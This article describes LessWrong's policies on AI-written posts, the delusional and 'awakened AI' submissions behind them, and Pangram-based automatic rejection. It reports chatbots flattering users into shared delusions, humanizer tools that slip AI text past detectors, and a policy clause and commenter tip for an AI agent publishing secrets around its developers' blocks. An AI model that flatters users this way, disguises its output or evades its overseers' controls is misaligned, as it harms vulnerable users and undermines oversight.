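# LessWrong's policy on AI-written posts

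## The AI-written submissions that LessWrong began to receive

LessWrong is an online forum for essays and discussion about artificial intelligence and rationality (roughly, how to form accurate beliefs and act on them). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and a small non-profit, Lightcone Infrastructure, now runs it. In March 2025 its moderators restricted posts written by or with heavy help from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They later barred first-time writers from using any AI text, and in March 2026 they replaced the main rule with labelled blocks and automatic rejection. The moderators made these rules in response to a change in what newcomers were submitting.

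Readers' votes raise or lower the score, called karma, of posts and users on LessWrong, but karma can only sort what is already on the site. When someone who has never posted or commented submits a piece, a member of the LessWrong team reads it and decides whether it appears. Most regulars are "approved users", whose posts go live without prior review, as the moderators explained in their March 2026 announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

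LessWrong's moderators were already reviewing newcomers' posts before AI-written text became common. In 2023 they described the dilemma they faced in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. If they let weak posts through and left the voting to readers, many people would waste time on them, and the downvoted posts would still appear in listings and search results. If they blocked the posts quietly, nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes. So they publish the posts they block, usually with a reason. They also told newcomers not to be afraid, since the worst outcome was some feedback. The arrangement works as long as a submission takes much more effort to write than to read. One moderator has put the reading time at a few minutes per new user, and a chatbot can produce a long essay in less time than that.

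### How many there were

LessWrong's moderators said they introduced the March 2025 policy because a growing number of posts and comments looked as if an LLM had written them, in whole or in part. They did not mention deluded authors as a reason. In the comments under the policy, a moderator estimated that the site was getting 4 or 5 LLM-written posts a day and called them much worse than the rest. That estimate covers AI-written posts on any subject.

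In July 2025 Raymond Arnold, a moderator who posts as Raemon, wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts in which they presented themselves as case studies and claimed to have discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to an LLM. The prose generally looked AI-written too. Arnold wished there were a standard essay to talk such people out of it, and invited someone to write one.

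Arnold then revised the number to an average of about 8 a day for the previous month, which would be June 2025. He took the figure from a table that another moderator, RobertM, had made for a separate discussion. The average was climbing and had once been below 1.

Part of the gap arises because the table left out comments, of which there were another 80 that month, or between two and three a day. Adding them gives nearly 11 a day, just inside the bottom of Arnold's range. His higher impression came from the morning queue, which usually held about 30 users and often 60. He felt that the team rejected more than half of them, probably more than three quarters, as LLM "slop" (slang for low-grade AI text). But the team disliked the job and put it off, so submissions piled up. Arnold also suspected that he was lumping different groups of users together. This second doubt matters more for estimating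 how common the strange posts were, because he never said which kinds of rejection the table covered. Eight a day is the firmest figure available, but it may include more than the case studies. Eight months later, Arnold recalled the July figure as 15 to 20 a day.

The March 2025 policy was probably not a response to chatbot delusion, since open discussion of deluded submitters on LessWrong came about four months later. Other forums had noticed the problem by then. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, the moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit community enthusiastic about AI, had been quietly banning people who believed that they had made an incredible discovery, or had created a god or become one. The outlet reported that the phenomenon began to get wider attention in early May.

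One exchange is a hint that people on LessWrong recognised the pattern early, though it is unclear whether it came before or after Arnold's July post. Under the March 2025 policy, a user asked how to format a post about the "coevolution" of a human and an artificial general intelligence, given that the text belonged to both of them. Someone replied that the user had probably been tricked by a sycophantic model, meaning one that tends to agree with and flatter its user whatever the merit of what the user says, and that this had been happening to a lot of people recently. The user was not persuaded, and answered that the conversations had been with all of the models, not just one.

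### What the submissions contained

The posts that prompted Arnold's appeal claim that a chatbot became conscious, or changed in some deep way, through talking with the author. These awakened-AI posts closely resemble one another. LessWrong writer JustisMills took up Arnold's invitation that same month with *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), which opens with a list of signs. The chatbot has picked a name for itself (often "Nova") and expressed gratitude or bliss about its new identity. It has told the user that their relationship is special and that the user is among the first to understand. Often the two have also developed a new framework for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and the framework tends to involve evolution or recursion.

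Another group of authors believed that they had made a scientific discovery with a chatbot's help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, which the LessWrong user eggsyntax published in September 2025, describes this group. They typically wrote about physics, mathematics, AI, cryptography or consciousness, often several at once, and had seldom published research in any of these fields. Their writing often used words such as "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence", along with terms they had invented.

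A lot of suspected AI writing was more ordinary than either. Commenters linked to the policy under LessWrong posts about male baldness, protein intake and the government of Qing China.

Arnold reported that by early 2026 there were far fewer submissions about awakenings and more of a sophisticated kind, in which the author and ChatGPT had spent months running experiments on a language model. The experiments were in the style of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings. They used ablation (switching off a component to see what changes) or altered the residual stream (the running signal that each layer of the network reads from and adds to). Many of these authors said that they were not experts, that their degree was in another field, and that they had made a good-faith effort to check the work. The posts usually didn't explain why the experiment should interest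 anyone.

The new posts, which reported experiments, were harder to reject. A post by an awakened persona called Nova is recognisable within a paragraph, but the moderators disagreed over whether a couple of the experiments were legitimate. Arnold noted that the new posts seemed to imitate the kind of entry-level interpretability work that LessWrong welcomes and that scholars produce at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

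Later in 2026 Arnold described another variety. Twice in one week, new users wrote that Claude had told them it was important for it to speak to its creators, and asked for help posting on its behalf, usually with a philosophical treatise attached. Arnold connected this with Claude Opus 4.7. He remained fairly confident that it was role-play, but these users troubled him more than the earlier ones. The people with awakened chatbots had seemed thrilled to be in a science-fiction story, while the new users seemed to think they had landed in one and ought to do the right thing, and he felt bad about just telling them not to post slop. He considered existential remarks from a model uninformative if the user was already talking to it about its existence. He would take such a plea seriously if, for example, the user had asked for a piece of web software and the model brought up a message for its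 creator unprompted.

### Why they came to LessWrong

A commenter named Stephen, replying to Arnold in July 2025, suspected that chatbots were sending people to LessWrong and spent twenty minutes checking. Stephen used free accounts in private browser windows to ask Grok, ChatGPT and a free model on deepai.org where to post this type of material, and all three suggested LessWrong. Claude and GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, also suggested it when Stephen asked from personal accounts in which LessWrong had already come up.

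This experiment is weak evidence because it involved only a handful of conversations, with no comparison to other topics, and the personal accounts were contaminated. Still, the result fits what submitters reported, since JustisMills lists a chatbot's recommendation of LessWrong among the signs. If chatbots steer such authors to LessWrong in particular, the site receives far more than its share, and nobody can estimate the total across the internet from the moderators' count of 10 to 20 a day. One reader had taken that count, from a single mid-sized forum, as a sign that the total must be enormous.

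### How a conversation can turn into a shared delusion

JustisMills offers an explanation that assumes neither an awakening nor an intent to deceive. An LLM is first trained to predict how a text will continue, and it becomes extremely good at picking up small clues about who wrote the text and what they want. At this stage it is a poor assistant. Given "chili recipe", it might produce a recipe or continue with a list of other recipes, as a web page would.

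Developers therefore train it further to answer consistently as one character and to give replies that people rate highly. When a question has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, they can reward the model for being right. Vaguer questions, such as whether an idea is profound or whether the model is conscious, have no answer key, so the training signal comes down to which replies people give a thumbs-up. The resulting system can detect what a particular user would like to hear and say it.

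Suppose a user wonders whether the chatbot is conscious and, as a game, talks to it as though it were. The user's slanted questions are clues, and they tilt the model's replies the same way. The user reads the replies as evidence and asks bolder questions, which are stronger clues. JustisMills quotes a Reddit user who described this happening. The person had adopted the chatbot's consciousness as a working premise, asked leading questions and got leading answers, and only saw the pattern afterwards. About a week after first using the chatbot, this person, who had no personal or family history of mental illness, entered a psychosis that lasted a week and a half and ended up in a mental health facility.

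OpenAI has admitted to a version of the training problem. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model absurdly flattering. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). This confirms that training on human approval can lead to flattery. It does not show that flattery produced the posts in LessWrong's queue, many of which arrived after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

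The same process can affect someone with no interest in machine consciousness. JustisMills warns that a model can infer that its user wants to be a serious researcher on the verge of success, and will then respond like the assistant in a film about that researcher. Its enthusiasm is therefore not evidence of the idea's quality. Asking it to be "brutally honest" is just as useless, because it then attacks everything, whether the work is good or bad.

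*LW Psychosis*, a first-person diary that a newcomer posted in October 2025, describes drafting an essay that accuses rationalists of assuming without grounds that an objective reality exists. The writer shows the draft to Sonar, a model from the company Perplexity, and its reply mentions Wittgenstein. The writer then asks for counterarguments and even a check for sycophancy, and Sonar's response concedes the point. The writer goes to bed pleased. In the next day's entry, the writer reads LessWrong's rejected posts and worries that a fondness for dashes will make the writing look AI-generated.

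The most substantial challenge to JustisMills came from a commenter at AE Studio, a company whose research includes AI consciousness. The commenter thought the essay implied that the whole phenomenon was just sloppy thinking by users, even though nobody knows whether current models can have experiences. JustisMills had guessed that models' claims to be conscious mirror a mood and involve no internal deception. In response, the commenter described then-unpublished experiments that used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features related to deception. Strengthening those features produced denials of subjective experience, while suppressing them produced claims of it. The commenter considered it at least as plausible that something strange was happening in some of these conversations and that the users who came across it lacked the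 vocabulary to describe it.

JustisMills welcomed the result, which supported the guess that the models were not lying, and narrowed the essay's claim. JustisMills allowed that AI systems might be conscious, but held that a model almost certainly does not become conscious because of its special exchanges with one user, and that whatever consciousness it has is probably the same when it helps with geometry homework. The commenter was unsure even of that, since a prompt can put a model into a quite different internal state, but agreed that strangers' chats with ChatGPT are poor evidence either way. That agreement is enough for a moderator's purposes. An awakened-AI post depends on the claim that one particular conversation changed something, and the experiments, which altered features inside models directly, do not support that claim.

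### What is known about the people who send them

LessWrong publishes its rejections, so the texts are public, but the submitters' states of mind are inferred from them. Arnold wrote of a "delusional state" and of people with "AI psychosis", but no clinician examined the submitters, and a person can write a recursive manifesto because of illness, credulity, loneliness or a taste for role-play. Arnold later preferred the term "AI mania" for most cases, and thought that nearly everyone who uses these systems has a mild form of the problems he listed.

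Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) provide clinical evidence from a different population in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They selected progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026 that contained AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and had two raters sort the rest by hand, which left 73 patients. Chatbot use had made psychosis worse in 28 of them, or 0.013% of everyone receiving care. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots innocuously, for example to look up recipes.

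Of the 28 whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than in the other two groups. But 24 had received outpatient treatment before, and the raters judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases. In 18 it had amplified existing symptoms. The raters put nobody in their category for harmful stories that patient and chatbot build together, which is close to what JustisMills describes. This is weaker evidence against JustisMills than it looks, because the raters worked from clinicians' notes without the chat logs, and a doctor's summary rarely records who suggested what.

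The 0.013% figure is probably too low, even for Vanderbilt's patients, because a case counted only if a clinician learned of the chatbot and wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues compare their figure with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure covers such signs from any cause, among users who mostly aren't patients. Neither figure measures what fraction of the people submitting posts to LessWrong are unwell.

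Whether chatbots cause these delusions is even less certain. *Characterizing the spiral*, a June 2026 review of the research on AI-associated delusions, found no reported case establishing that a chatbot had caused one. In any given case, the chatbot may have started the delusion, strengthened it, or merely supplied its subject matter. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Given GPT-4o's record of flattery, this suggests the model may have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing over the same period.

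### The checks that a would-be discoverer can run

For people who thought they had found something, eggsyntax proposed three tests, in order of effort. The first takes a few minutes. The author opens a leading model that has never seen the work, with memory and personalisation off, and decides in advance how much weight to give its answer. Using a prompt that eggsyntax supplies, the author then uploads the work and asks whether the project is scientifically valid and new, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is right. The author also mentions that some people do real research with LLMs while others have been fooled, and asks which this is. The prompt does not reveal who wrote the work, because models tend to validate work that users present as their own. A discouraged author will want to take the criticism back to the original chatbot for a rebuttal, but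 eggsyntax warns against this.

The test is a little odd because it uses a chatbot to check whether a chatbot has misled the user, and eggsyntax concedes elsewhere in the essay that LLMs cannot be trusted to judge ideas objectively. It is more useful for rejecting ideas than for confirming them, since a harsh verdict carries some weight when the model can't tell what answer the user hopes for, while a favorable one adds little.

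The second test is ordinary empirical science, though pure mathematics is exempt. The writer states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could refute it, publicly registers the prediction, and then runs the experiment. Anyone who passes moves on to the third test, which is to write the shortest and plainest account possible, link to the data, and politely ask for feedback. In their rejection notices, LessWrong's moderators similarly recommend a short piece built on the author's strongest argument over a long, comprehensive essay.

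The second test drew the sharpest criticism. The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that much good science has no hypothesis, or no experiment, and that the intended readers would see a list of requirements as a way to win the argument. He thought it would be better to ask whether they know the state of the art in their field and whether they have done the hard work that would make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the test, reasoning that the typical claimed breakthrough is a set of loosely worded descriptions that predict nothing, and that its author would take any statement that hypotheses are sometimes optional as applying to their own work.

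Some readers on Twitter and Reddit drew a cruder lesson from the essay, that any use of an LLM in science is ridiculous. eggsyntax rejected this in an addendum, saying that ideas have to be judged by their content, though it would be convenient if AI involvement were enough to settle whether an idea was good. A moderator with a few minutes for each new user can seldom judge the content of a claimed advance in physics, but can often tell that a chatbot wrote it.

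## What the rules allow and forbid

LessWrong's first policy on AI text resembles a suggestion that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made seven months earlier. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (August 2024) proposed that people who post AI-written or AI-edited text on LessWrong should have to improve it first, unless they present it openly as a sample of AI writing. Gwern objected to people slipping in AI text as an inferior substitute for their own work, but had no objection to labelled samples, even as a joke whose punchline is that an AI wrote the piece, since readers could vote on them.

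Gwern wanted people who used LLMs in their writing to check that every reference existed and supported its claim, and that any LLM edits to their prose were improvements. Gwern opposed a ban on AI as such and was still excited about its potential to make people better writers. But Gwern would treat comments that were just raw ChatGPT answers as spam, with downvotes and bans, because they contribute nothing that readers couldn't get by pasting a comment into ChatGPT themselves.

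On this view, human work makes AI text acceptable. LessWrong's moderators began with the same idea in 2025 but had largely abandoned it a year later.

### The policy of March 2025

In a policy published on 24 March 2025, LessWrong's moderators asked people not to submit unedited or lightly edited LLM content. Authors could still use an LLM as a writing or research assistant, but they had to add significant value beyond what it produced, meet a high standard of quality and vouch for everything in the result.

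Vouching for AI-written text takes careful checking. One administrator writes with base models, which have been through only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they are given. In a thread about near-death experiences, the model generated a false claim that the administrator had been through more than five of them, which would have strongly supported the administrator's argument if true. Smaller inventions are common and easy to miss, so the administrator reads everything three or four times.

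The moderators gave a rough guideline of at least one minute of work per 50 words, or 30 minutes for a 1,500-word essay. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read the essay three times and edit it for 12 minutes. Most people need far longer to write 1,500 words, and nobody else can check whether the author spent the 30 minutes. The moderators also ruled out any information that the author could not verify, had not verified or did not understand.

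The rules' last requirement, that authors avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant, turned out to matter most. One commenter thought a vague prompt followed by careful proofreading would satisfy the policy, and was told the result would almost certainly fail on style. Another, who relied on Claude to translate unusual thoughts into normal language, offered two comments from the same discussion as a test. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes and the unaided one had 1. A moderator preferred the unaided comment and thought the other might well have earned a warning, despite a disclosure at the bottom.

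The moderators make no exceptions for disability or for people writing in a second language. They argued that a writer's reason for using an LLM doesn't change the quality of the text, and that they don't have time to investigate whose reasons are legitimate.

Authors could still include AI text that they hadn't improved, in two ways. They could put it in a collapsible section, which stays closed until a reader clicks on it, as long as they labelled it and the post made sense with the section closed. A chatbot transcript from the author's research could go there, for example. Authors could also quote AI text to analyse it, if they said which model had produced it and how they had prompted it, and if their own part of the post was substantive. A writer could quote two models' answers to a moral dilemma to compare them, but not a model's summary of utilitarianism to avoid writing one.

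### Posts by AI agents

The moderators also wrote rules addressed directly to AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, such as submitting a post. An agent may type text and click the submit button, but it must normally work with a human who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the piece and vouches for it. The primary author must be a human who already has an account.

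The one exception is that an agent may post without a human if it has information that is not widely known and a thought-through belief that publishing it would substantially increase the probability of a good future for humanity. It may do so even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. LessWrong's moderators consider the exception more likely to apply to an agent that is the only copy of itself, whose existence is not public, and which is at or beyond what most experts believe to be the frontier of AI capabilities. An agent in doubt should contact a moderator. The exception amounts to a whistleblowing channel for a secret system inside a laboratory. The users who later asked to post treatises on Claude's behalf were in a very different situation, since Claude is a public product with many copies.

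One commenter warned that developers worried about leaks might block their agents from visiting pages that encourage whistleblowing, and suggested giving an email address instead of a link. An agent would be more likely to have learned the address from its training data, and developers would be less likely to have blocked it.

An animal advocate asked whether the exception could cover posts that would benefit animals or AI systems. The advocate compared the rule to a forum for adults that lets children speak only when it benefits adults, which would silence a child who wanted to speak out against child abuse. Another commenter answered that the exception was already broad enough, because many people are distressed by animal suffering and some worry about AI suffering, so a post that reduced either would benefit those people too.

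The objection to this answer was that animals would then matter only as long as some human cared about them. The commenter who gave the answer replied that weighing all life without regard to species leads to strange conclusions, such as leaving an infection untreated because the bacteria outnumber the patient. The response was that one can give a human far more moral weight than a bacterium and still give the bacterium some weight of its own.

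The answer also stretches the wording. An agent must believe its post would *substantially* raise the chance of a good future for humanity, and making some people feel better about farm animals hardly meets that standard. The moderators later added a notice to the policy confirming that the section on agents, including this clause, is unchanged.

### The ban for first-time writers

The moderators later added another notice to the 2025 policy. Under it, first-time writers may not use any AI text in their submissions, and the rest of the guidance applies only to established users. The notice is missing from a copy of the policy from about April 2025 but had appeared by February 2026.

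For newcomers, this ruled out the bargain Gwern had proposed, because a first-time writer could spend a day checking and rewriting an LLM's draft and still break the rule.

### What has counted as LLM output since March 2026

In March 2026, LessWrong's moderators admitted that the old policy's style requirement had made it "a de-facto ban on LLM use", which they had enforced unevenly. They replaced the policy with a definition of "LLM output" and a rule about where such text must go.

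| Kind of text | LLM output? |
|---|---|
| Written entirely by an LLM | Yes |
| Written by a human, then substantially edited by an LLM | Yes |
| Written by an LLM, then edited by a human | Yes |
| Written by a human, then lightly edited by an LLM | No |
| Written by a human, using facts, arguments or examples found or developed with an LLM | No |
| Computer code | No |

Authors must put LLM output in an LLM content block, a labelled section that names the model. They may instead use a collapsible section if everything inside it is LLM output. If the section mixes human and LLM text, they must put blocks around the LLM parts.

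The third row of the table shows the main change from the 2025 policy. Under that policy, an established user could turn an LLM's draft into an acceptable post by working on it. Now the draft still counts as LLM output however much the user revises it, because the moderators want readers to be able to take unlabelled text as a person's own testimony.

The moderators did not define "substantially" beyond a footnote reading "We'll know it when we see it." Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, wrote in the comments that an LLM may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences or propose moving a section. He said the editing is no longer light if the LLM rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs.

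### How the definition applies to particular cases

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, often dictates a rough draft of a post. He gives Gemini the recording, samples of his past writing and instructions to preserve his voice, then edits the result. Under his reading of the policy's definition of LLM output, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as such. He said he would instead have broken the rule or published on a personal blog.

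The moderators accepted all four posts that Nanda linked to. Habryka admitted that he hadn't thought of dictation when considering the policy, and said that a dictated post needs no block if the editing after transcription is light. Under a different test, suggested in another reply on LessWrong, the post is fine if Nanda would never have to answer a reader who asks why he is so confident of some claim by saying that he doesn't believe it and that the LLM changed his meaning. Nanda suggested that the rule should refer to text "written or dictated by a human", and got a favourable answer, but the definition still doesn't mention dictation, so an author who knows only the definition could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a dictated post.

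Nanda also asked whether authors could simply declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. The moderators were wary of this. One said it was roughly the right standard, but that people, including some with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Authors who think they meet it can message the moderators before publishing to ask permission to leave out the blocks.

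Another user's experience gives this wariness some support. The user was dictating a long series of posts and having Claude clean up the transcripts. Two-thirds of the way through, they saw no real drop in quality. When they reread the transcripts, they found them basically useless to anyone else and ended up replacing almost every sentence by hand. They mostly blamed their dictation, which had explained too little, rather than Claude. Still, an author who can misjudge a whole series that badly can't reliably judge how well it expresses their views.

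The rule on borrowed language caused more confusion. A human-written post may use arguments that an LLM helped to develop, but if the author "borrows language" from the LLM, the text no longer counts as human-written. One commenter called this completely unworkable, since anyone who talks to LLMs regularly will pick up terms from them and can't label every use. A moderator replied that the rule covers whole phrases, such as the headings that ChatGPT and Claude often write, and not individual terms or useful concepts. Another commenter had told an LLM about a recurring experience and wanted to use the LLM's description of it, a process "having reached equilibrium", but explain those words independently. That appears to be allowed, because the words name an idea and the explanation is the commenter's own.

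Authors may take advice from an LLM if they make the changes by hand. One commenter, who asks for suggestions and types in any changes without copying and pasting, was told that this avoids the problem the moderators had in mind. One moderator thought that people doing serious writing were arguably making a mistake if they didn't work this way. The new editor supports it by letting an LLM leave comments in the margin of a draft.

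If an author heavily edits an LLM's summary of a conversation, the text goes in a block with a label such as "LLM+Human". Authors who quote someone else's text and suspect that an LLM wrote it should also put it in a block or a collapsible section, and can mention the suspicion in the label.

### The faint design of the blocks

An LLM content block opens with a line naming the model and closes with a small mark. The text in between looks much like the rest of the post, except that it is in a sans-serif font. The moderators demonstrated the block by having Claude Opus 4.6 write part of their announcement. Several readers thought the block was only one sentence or paragraph long. One was about to complain that the announcement broke its own policy, then reread it and found that Claude's text was in a block.

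A commenter who edits Gwern.net had tried using a sans-serif font to mark editors' insertions, and found that even the people who had chosen the font often failed to notice it. Some readers follow LessWrong through a feed reader that ignores the block's formatting, so they never see the difference.

The blocks marking AI text were deliberately faint. The moderator who defended this design wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, without constantly reminding them. This moderator thought a large, obtrusive block would discourage authors from labelling their text and from using AI assistance at all, and considered the latter a bad direction for the site. But another moderator wanted the blocks to look more like quotations, so that people skimming wouldn't mistake an LLM's words for the author's.

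Authors will avoid a label that puts readers off, as the defender says, but a fainter font only partly solves this. Nanda expected to assume that any block was probably slop. He also called the format "intrusive", though he withdrew that after looking at the examples again. Another reader liked the blocks because they would show which authors to ignore. Authors have reason to worry about readers like these even if the label is discreet.

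### Whether the revision amounts to a ban

Some users nevertheless read the revision as a ban on substantial LLM use. The moderators had announced that they would enforce what they called the "no LLM output" rule more strictly, and would now automatically reject approved users' posts that an AI-text detector scored too high. A moderator replied that the detector skips text inside LLM content blocks, because the blocks would otherwise be unusable, and that the new policy was "almost strictly more permissive" than the old one.

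As the rules are written, the moderator is mostly right. Authors can now display LLM text openly in the body of a post, in an assistant's style and without spending a minute on every 50 words, as long as they label it. The main exception is that established users can no longer publish an LLM draft without a label, which the 2025 policy allowed if they had thoroughly checked it and rewritten it until the assistant's style was gone.

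The critics' reading makes more sense for people who had been posting such drafts, or who had ignored the old rule without consequences. They must now label their text, and a detector may reject it if they don't. Calling this a ban is an exaggeration, but these users could previously post such text without a label, even if the rules didn't always allow it.

The March 2026 rules appear to remain in force. In August 2026 the page for the 2025 policy directed readers to a newer policy for everything except AI agents. It also still carried the notice barring first-time writers from using any AI text. That doesn't quite fit the revision, because LessWrong's moderators wrote in March 2026 that they were "pretty unlikely" to approve a new user's post made up largely of LLM content blocks, which leaves a small chance of approval.

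## How AI-written posts are detected and rejected

LessWrong runs new posts through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. If the score is above a threshold, the software rejects the post automatically. If it is below, an approved user's post goes live, while a first-time writer's post waits for a moderator, who can still reject it for sounding like AI or for other weaknesses. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a moderator suggested judging doubtful cases by whether the text scores highly on Pangram and whether it reads like LLM writing.

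When a post is automatically rejected, its author gets a notice with a one-line reason, "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work," and a link to a fuller explanation. For texts that are not clearly human, moderators have also used a longer notice, which is headed "Not obviously not Language Model" and links to the LLM policy. They don't have to be sure that an LLM wrote the text to reject it. In one version, they add that people who have developed ideas at length with a chatbot, especially about philosophy, physics or AI, will most likely not get approved on those topics. They recommend the Sequences Highlights, a selection of the site's founding essays, and a much narrower subject for the next attempt.

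An author who did write the text can message the moderators through Intercom, the site's chat tool, to "convince us you're a real person", but the moderators say they may or may not allow the post even then. The rejected text appears in the public moderation log. When the moderators set up that list in 2023, they invited authors to dispute a decision in the monthly open thread or in a post of their own (LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*).

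*A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection* says the moderators rejected a newcomer's first post, about Transformers (the type of network behind LLMs), mainly because its style resembled AI writing. The moderators also rejected the newcomer's polite protest as LLM-reliant work.

### Judging by style in 2025

Before automatic detection, moderators identified AI writing by how it sounded. Words such as "delve" and "tapestry" were well-known signs. In the comments on the March 2025 policy, one moderator was confident of recognising LLM prose, and guessed that a prompt would take at least half an hour to devise if it was to hide it for long. Moderators rejected text that looked AI-written or warned its author, and eventually deleted posts or banned people. They did this to several users a day.

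A commenter pointed out that people and software had become good at spotting the chatbot prose of mid-2024, but that OpenAI and Google had since begun to improve their models' style. A moderator agreed that AI-written submissions had already become much harder to tell from human ones in the previous month or two, and thought the moderators' detection method might stop working within months. Another moderator later wrote that the team would have to automate more of the work.

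Judging posts by how they sounded also made enforcement uneven, because approved users' posts went live first and someone then had to notice them and decide to object. Two cases from autumn 2025 illustrate this.

### The posts on an AGI ban and on NATO

In September 2025 a lawyer published *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, which argues that a law against artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs concrete thresholds, like those in nuclear treaties, and can't just prohibit whatever might cause extinction. Kave, a moderator, commented that the post did not break the letter of the policy and that the author had clearly thought about the subject for a long time, even if much of the prose looked like verbatim LLM output.

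Kave complained that the phrasing made it hard to trust the author's claims about their own experience. In one line of the post, the author claimed that, as a lawyer, they could not overstate how badly a certain type of definition fails. A person might notice that this is stronger than they mean if they typed it themselves, but they are more likely to think it sounds about right when they read it in a draft written for them.

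The lawyer replied that an LLM had only edited the post, to make it better for LessWrong, and asked what counted as "LLM writing". The lawyer also asked whether it included a post about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 by another user, Buck, who had recently described how he wrote it. Kave had disliked the prose of Buck's post but hadn't noticed that it was AI, and took not noticing as a sign that the post was acceptable. Buck's post also had fewer upvotes. The lawyer's was the second most upvoted of its week, and Kave wanted to be able to tell people whose posts were rejected that this one had been explicitly borderline.

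Readers were also unsure about the post. One put it through an online detector, which rated about 60% of it as AI-written, while another thought it was clearly fine. The author reported hand-typing one of the lines in question, about an AGI ban that is "80% avoided", but promised to avoid LLM editing in future. Kave said that LessWrong's moderators mostly step in when they think something is going wrong, and that they wrote the LLM policy largely for egregious cases such as pasted ChatGPT sessions. Kave conceded that the inconsistency of this approach probably has drawbacks.

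A November 2025 post argued that NATO was dangerously unaware that its military edge was slipping. Its author was less apologetic, having used an LLM to turn a handwritten draft, which supplied the facts and overall structure, into flowing prose. The author argued that spending hours removing every trace of AI would defeat the purpose of using it, and that a large fraction of LessWrong posts probably had AI help already. The author agreed to abide by the moderators' judgement but wanted to know what AI use was allowed, and offered to mark everything as AI content and let readers decide.

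A moderator answered that making prose flow changes more than its surface. An LLM that expands a draft has to choose the qualifiers and the logical connections between sentences, and readers can learn more from these than from the facts. Readers then can't tell which of them the author meant. The moderator recommended putting the AI text in a box and writing the connecting prose by hand. The author couldn't just mark everything as AI, because labelling human writing as AI also broke the rules.

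The lawyer and the NATO author both said they started from their own ideas and used an LLM for the wording. The lawyer's post passed as a borderline case, while the NATO author was told to keep AI prose in a box. The NATO author had asked for more help with the prose, which may justify the difference. But by Kave's own account, whether a moderator objected also depended on whether anyone noticed the AI and how popular the post was.

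### Automatic rejection for established users

In March 2026 the moderators admitted that they had enforced the old policy mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones, which they blamed on their own choices in setting up their moderation system. The software had already been checking new users' posts for some months, and they now extended automatic rejection to approved users. They also lowered the threshold after seeing what was being submitted, but did not announce the number. Text inside LLM content blocks is exempt.

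The new system soon rejected a post by James Miller, an economics professor at Smith College who had been writing on LessWrong since it began. His previous article, written with AI help and published in January, had reached 156 karma. The rejected post was about why AI will destroy most jobs, and he had worked on it for a long time. Miller said he had relied on AI for writing since a stroke two years earlier, and asked the moderators to let the post through.

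They sympathised, and told him to put the text in an LLM content block. Miller inserted a block at the top of the article but left the text outside it, so the exemption didn't apply. With ChatGPT's help he then put the text inside a block, but the site treated the article as already submitted. A moderator advised him to start a new post, because LessWrong couldn't automatically re-evaluate a rejected one. Miller remarked that the block was not easy for a non-programmer to use.

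As the moderators had promised, the rule applied to him, a professor with a well-received earlier post, just as it would to a stranger. His case also shows that a correctable labelling mistake can end in rejection when software makes the first decision. Moderators were more lenient when they handled violations by hand. One told an established user that a passage from Gemini, quoted between typed markers, probably belonged in a block, but took no action because the rules were new.

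### How often Pangram is wrong

Pangram rarely flags human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged one (0.02%), though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives among 200 human texts, though that sample is too small to rule out a rate of about 1%.

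If Pangram misclassified human-written LessWrong posts as often as it did the scientific abstracts, and people submitted 500 such posts a month, it would wrongly reject about one every ten months, or one every two months at the upper limit. This estimate is rough because none of these tests used LessWrong posts or LessWrong's threshold. A moderator who vouched for Pangram's reliability conceded that the site has no independent record of which posts were written by people and which by AI. LessWrong would need such a record to count its false positives.

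Pangram mistakes AI text for human text far more often than the reverse. The test on scientific abstracts also included 400 abstracts rewritten by each LLM version. The share that Pangram labelled as fully human ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and depended strongly on which model had rewritten them. *Synthetic Sources?* reported that Pangram caught every AI text, but LLMs had generated those texts rather than rewriting human ones, which probably made them easier to detect. AI text is even harder to detect when someone deliberately disguises it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) put AI rewrites through "humanizers", programs that disguise AI prose, and detectors then caught fewer than 4% of them.

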